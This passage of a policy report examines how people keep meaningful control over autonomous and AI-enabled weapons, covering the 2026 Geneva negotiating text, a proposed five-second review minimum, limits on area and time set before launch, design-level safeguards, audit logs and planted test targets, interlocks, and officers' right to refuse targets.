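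The June memorandum then required agencies to make sure no company could disable or block AI that the armed forces depend on. The law firm Crowell reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

The government has a strong argument against letting suppliers limit how the military uses their AI. A crew needs to know that its software will work in battle, and voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. The argument for supplier limits is that the Pentagon's own standard is vague, while a contract can rule out a specific use. But a contract binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can go to another. OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements on human control.

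### What negotiators kept and removed in Geneva

Governments discuss international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

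According to this summary, states must exercise control and human judgement to ensure that their use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and the text specifies how people exercise both. It also requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Neither the chair's summary nor the one by Human Rights Watch mentions a duty to ensure that a person can intervene after launch.

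Negotiators kept the word "control" even though the United States had rejected "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Human Rights Watch lists other language that negotiators removed, and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

| Removed from the text | Why it matters for a switch or a check |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | A commander can't use a stop button that engineers left out |
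| Predictability and reliability | A crew has to know what a weapon will do to set sensible limits on it |
| Explainability and traceability | Investigators need to find out why a weapon fired and who approved it |
| International law other than humanitarian law | Human rights law also covers police and border forces |
| Ethical considerations | Some people object to machines targeting humans even where the law allows it |

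The chair called the outcome "a monumental result" and said every delegation had made difficult concessions. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Both descriptions are plausible. The text contains the most detailed language on human control that negotiators have agreed on so far, but the deletions removed much of what would have helped an outsider check whether the control was real.

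### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, tried and failed to start negotiations on a rulebook. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties supported negotiations before the conference. That is about 55% of the 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block negotiations.

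| Who | New binding rules? | What role should people have? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, existing law is enough | An "appropriate" level of judgement, which varies with the weapon and mission |
| Russia | No, it sees no convincing case for them | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses |
| States seeking a treaty | Yes | Meaningful or "context-appropriate" control, for many of them throughout the weapon's life |
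| ICRC | Yes, in a new protocol | Control through bans on some weapons and limits on the rest |

American diplomats argue that a fixed standard would hold back their forces against enemies who follow none. They also argue that no single threshold can suit every weapon, since a gun that shoots down drones may need less human input than an attack drone over a city. This second argument is a good objection to requiring the same check everywhere, but the ICRC does not propose that. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* calls for a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

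Those limits are close to the directive's existing requirements on time and area. The larger disagreements are about weapons that target people, which the directive permits after senior review, and about whether the rules should bind states. A government can change its national policy whenever it wants, and other countries cannot enforce it.

Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. Austria replied that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone used the lasers widely. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the ICRC itself says autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

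### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants at least five seconds to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the road. Their understanding improved with more time, but the gains shrank after about seven seconds. Research on telling friend from foe in combat suggested an upper limit, because position updates about ten seconds late made identification markedly worse.

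The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles, but not defences against incoming munitions. Commanders could waive it. ARI presents five seconds as a minimum and expects commanders to require more time when civilians are nearby or targets are ambiguous.

A five-second wait would delay a planned strike only slightly. An officer with 60 targets an hour would spend five minutes of that hour waiting. But the wait would not address most of the failures in recent wars. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was already taking four times the minimum. The circuit-board experiment also found that inattentive reviewers can take as long as attentive ones.

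The exemption would also have covered most of the known accidents. In four of the five shootdowns, the crew or its computer wrongly identified the aircraft as an incoming missile, so the rule would not have applied. In the fifth, the Vincennes crew had several minutes. ARI cites the RAF Tornado shootdown as a case in which the firing crew had less than ten seconds, but by the British account they had about a minute.

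The rule could help most with guns and drones that track people or vehicles, where software might otherwise let an operator fire as soon as it marks a target. Driving studies can't establish that five seconds is enough for these weapons, because a driver only has to understand the road ahead, while an operator may have to work out whether a man is carrying a rifle or a rake. Experimenters could give soldiers five, 20 or 60 seconds to check each target in the same set and compare how many wrongly marked targets they catch.

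### Limits set before launch

Limits on area, duration and type of target are the main remedy for a lost communications link, because they work even when nobody can reach the weapon. If one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre, a drone that searches 4 square kilometres for ten minutes will meet fewer than one on average, while one that searches 40 square kilometres for an hour will meet 40.

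Tighter limits mean the drone will find fewer enemy vehicles as well as fewer civilian ones. If enemy vehicles were spread as evenly as civilian ones, the limits would reduce both by the same proportion, and the share of attacks that hit civilians would stay the same. The limits lower that share only if the commander knows where or when the enemy is concentrated, so they work best for forces with good intelligence.

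Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that such limits can amount to meaningful human control even when nobody supervises the weapon in flight. Wood (2026) compares the weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls the temperature without approving each burst of heat. If a colleague with a medical condition falls ill in the cold, the person who set the thermostat still had control but used it badly.

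Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are moving but farmers are at home. Wood adds that if meaningful control required a person to direct every attack, it would in effect ban autonomous weapons, including missile defences that navies have used for decades.

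Users, however, can't foresee everything that will change. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* points out that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change. No testing can predict every outcome. For example, farmers might start working at night because drones hunt by day. If there is a 1% chance each minute that civilians enter the area, the risk is 1% for a shell that lands after a minute but about 21% for a drone that arrives after 24 minutes.

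Wood accepts that longer distances and delays call for more precautions. Wood also assumes that forces act in good faith and that weapons do not keep learning after launch. Wood and the critics disagree partly about what "control" means. For Wood, it means that the weapon carries out what a person decided, whereas critics want someone to be able to change the outcome when the facts change. A person who launches a weapon without a communications link has control in Wood's sense until impact, but cannot change the outcome after launch.

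Wood's view has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the people who launch the weapon. The operators who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia couldn't blame software for choosing the propane tank. But holding operators responsible doesn't protect the people at the station. Limits set in advance are probably enough at sea or on an empty stretch of front, where little is likely to change, but they are not enough in a city, where civilians constantly come and go.

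### Control in design and command

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, would move the main safeguard to the design stage. He gives the example of soldiers who hear that an attacker is driving a white van and then see one. They risk killing a family if they fire and missing a bomb if they don't. Santoro argues that commanders and lawyers should decide in advance how to balance those risks and build the answer into the system, because a frightened soldier with seconds to decide will not balance them consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each target.

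Critics object that battles differ too much for a model to learn from earlier ones. Santoro replies that a person under stress may do no better with a new situation. That is persuasive when the person has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but less so when they have information the system lacks, as the people on the carrier did when they recognised the Gettysburg's target as friendly.

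Design-level control suits missile defence well, because there may be no time for anything else. Its main danger is that one design mistake can affect every unit, whereas a careless operator endangers only the aircraft that their own battery is tracking. For example, the Patriot's programmers defined anti-radiation missiles too broadly, so every battery with that software could mistake a descending jet for one.

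Monitoring a whole system for problems is also difficult. If the share of wrong targets doubled from 5% to 10%, monitors could expect only five extra mistakes in 100 attacks. They would see those only if someone investigated who had been hit, which can take weeks.

Just Security's article proposes spreading control across designers, commanders and operators. Lawyers would work with the engineers from the start, because choices about training data and screen layout affect whether an operator can later tell a fighter from a civilian. This would make development slower and more expensive, but using both design and approval is still better than choosing one, since each can catch mistakes that the other misses. For example, an officer can learn from a recent photograph that a school has opened in an old barracks, which good design alone would not reveal.

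### Measuring whether reviewers look

Logs of approval times and rejection rates can help show when operators have begun approving out of habit. They cost little to keep once the software exists, but armed forces would have to protect them because enemies could use them to learn how targeting works. The Department of Defense directive already calls for weapons technology that the department's personnel can audit, but it does not require anyone to record how long an approval took.

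A log that records only that a check took place can mislead, as a tally of the nurses' signatures would have. Reviewers who know that commanders judge them by time spent on each file can also leave one open while they do something else. A log would be more useful if it recorded which images and intercepts an officer opened, and whether the officer reached a view before seeing the machine's output.

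Planted false targets measure attention more directly, because the testers know which targets are false. If one target in 100 is planted and each officer reviews 160 per shift, a team of ten would see about 50 planted targets in three shifts. If the team caught 40 of them, its catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a team that approves nearly everything, but not to rank individual officers.

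The two methods are more useful together because they give an estimate of how many real mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted mistakes, and the log shows that they rejected 30 real proposals that later proved wrong. If real mistakes are as hard to spot as planted ones, the machine made about 50 and reviewers missed about 20. If planted mistakes are easier to spot, reviewers missed more than 20.

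The main risk is that a planted target could reach a weapon. Armed forces could use planted targets only in exercises, or have a separate system stop each one after the officer has answered. Exercises are safer, but officers may behave better in them than they do several nights into a real campaign. Planted targets could also improve reviewing if officers expected feedback on their results.

### Physical keys and the right to refuse

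A physical interlock is meant to keep a safeguard from being switched off by accident or through a software change. The directive calls for protection against tampering but does not require a key or a removable part. A key makes more sense on a land-based gun that can fire at people than on a ship expecting missiles, where the crew would probably leave the key turned to allow firing. An interlock also has to show what it is blocking, which the standby setting in the second Patriot shootdown did not do.

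None of this helps an officer who sees that a target is wrong but is afraid to reject it. Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a doubtful target is seldom clearly unlawful. The directive requires the services to train operators to exercise judgement, but it has no clause protecting operators who reject a target. The evidence that such a clause is needed comes mostly from Gaza, where officers described superiors shouting for more targets.

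Officers with a right to refuse without penalty would sometimes block valid strikes out of caution. That is acceptable for a planned strike, which a commander can usually order again once someone has found better evidence. It would be much harder to accept on a ship under attack, where one refusal could let the attacker sink the ship.

The right to refuse would mean little if commanders could just ask another officer. Suppose each officer has a 40% chance of approving a wrong target, and the commander can ask up to three officers until one agrees. If they judge independently, the chance of approval rises to 78%, even though nobody has been punished for refusing. A commander should therefore need new evidence before asking again, and the next officer should form a separate view before seeing the first officer's reasons. Kahn and colleagues have suggested experiments with whole teams, which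 could test whether officers use such a right when a superior is waiting for the answer.
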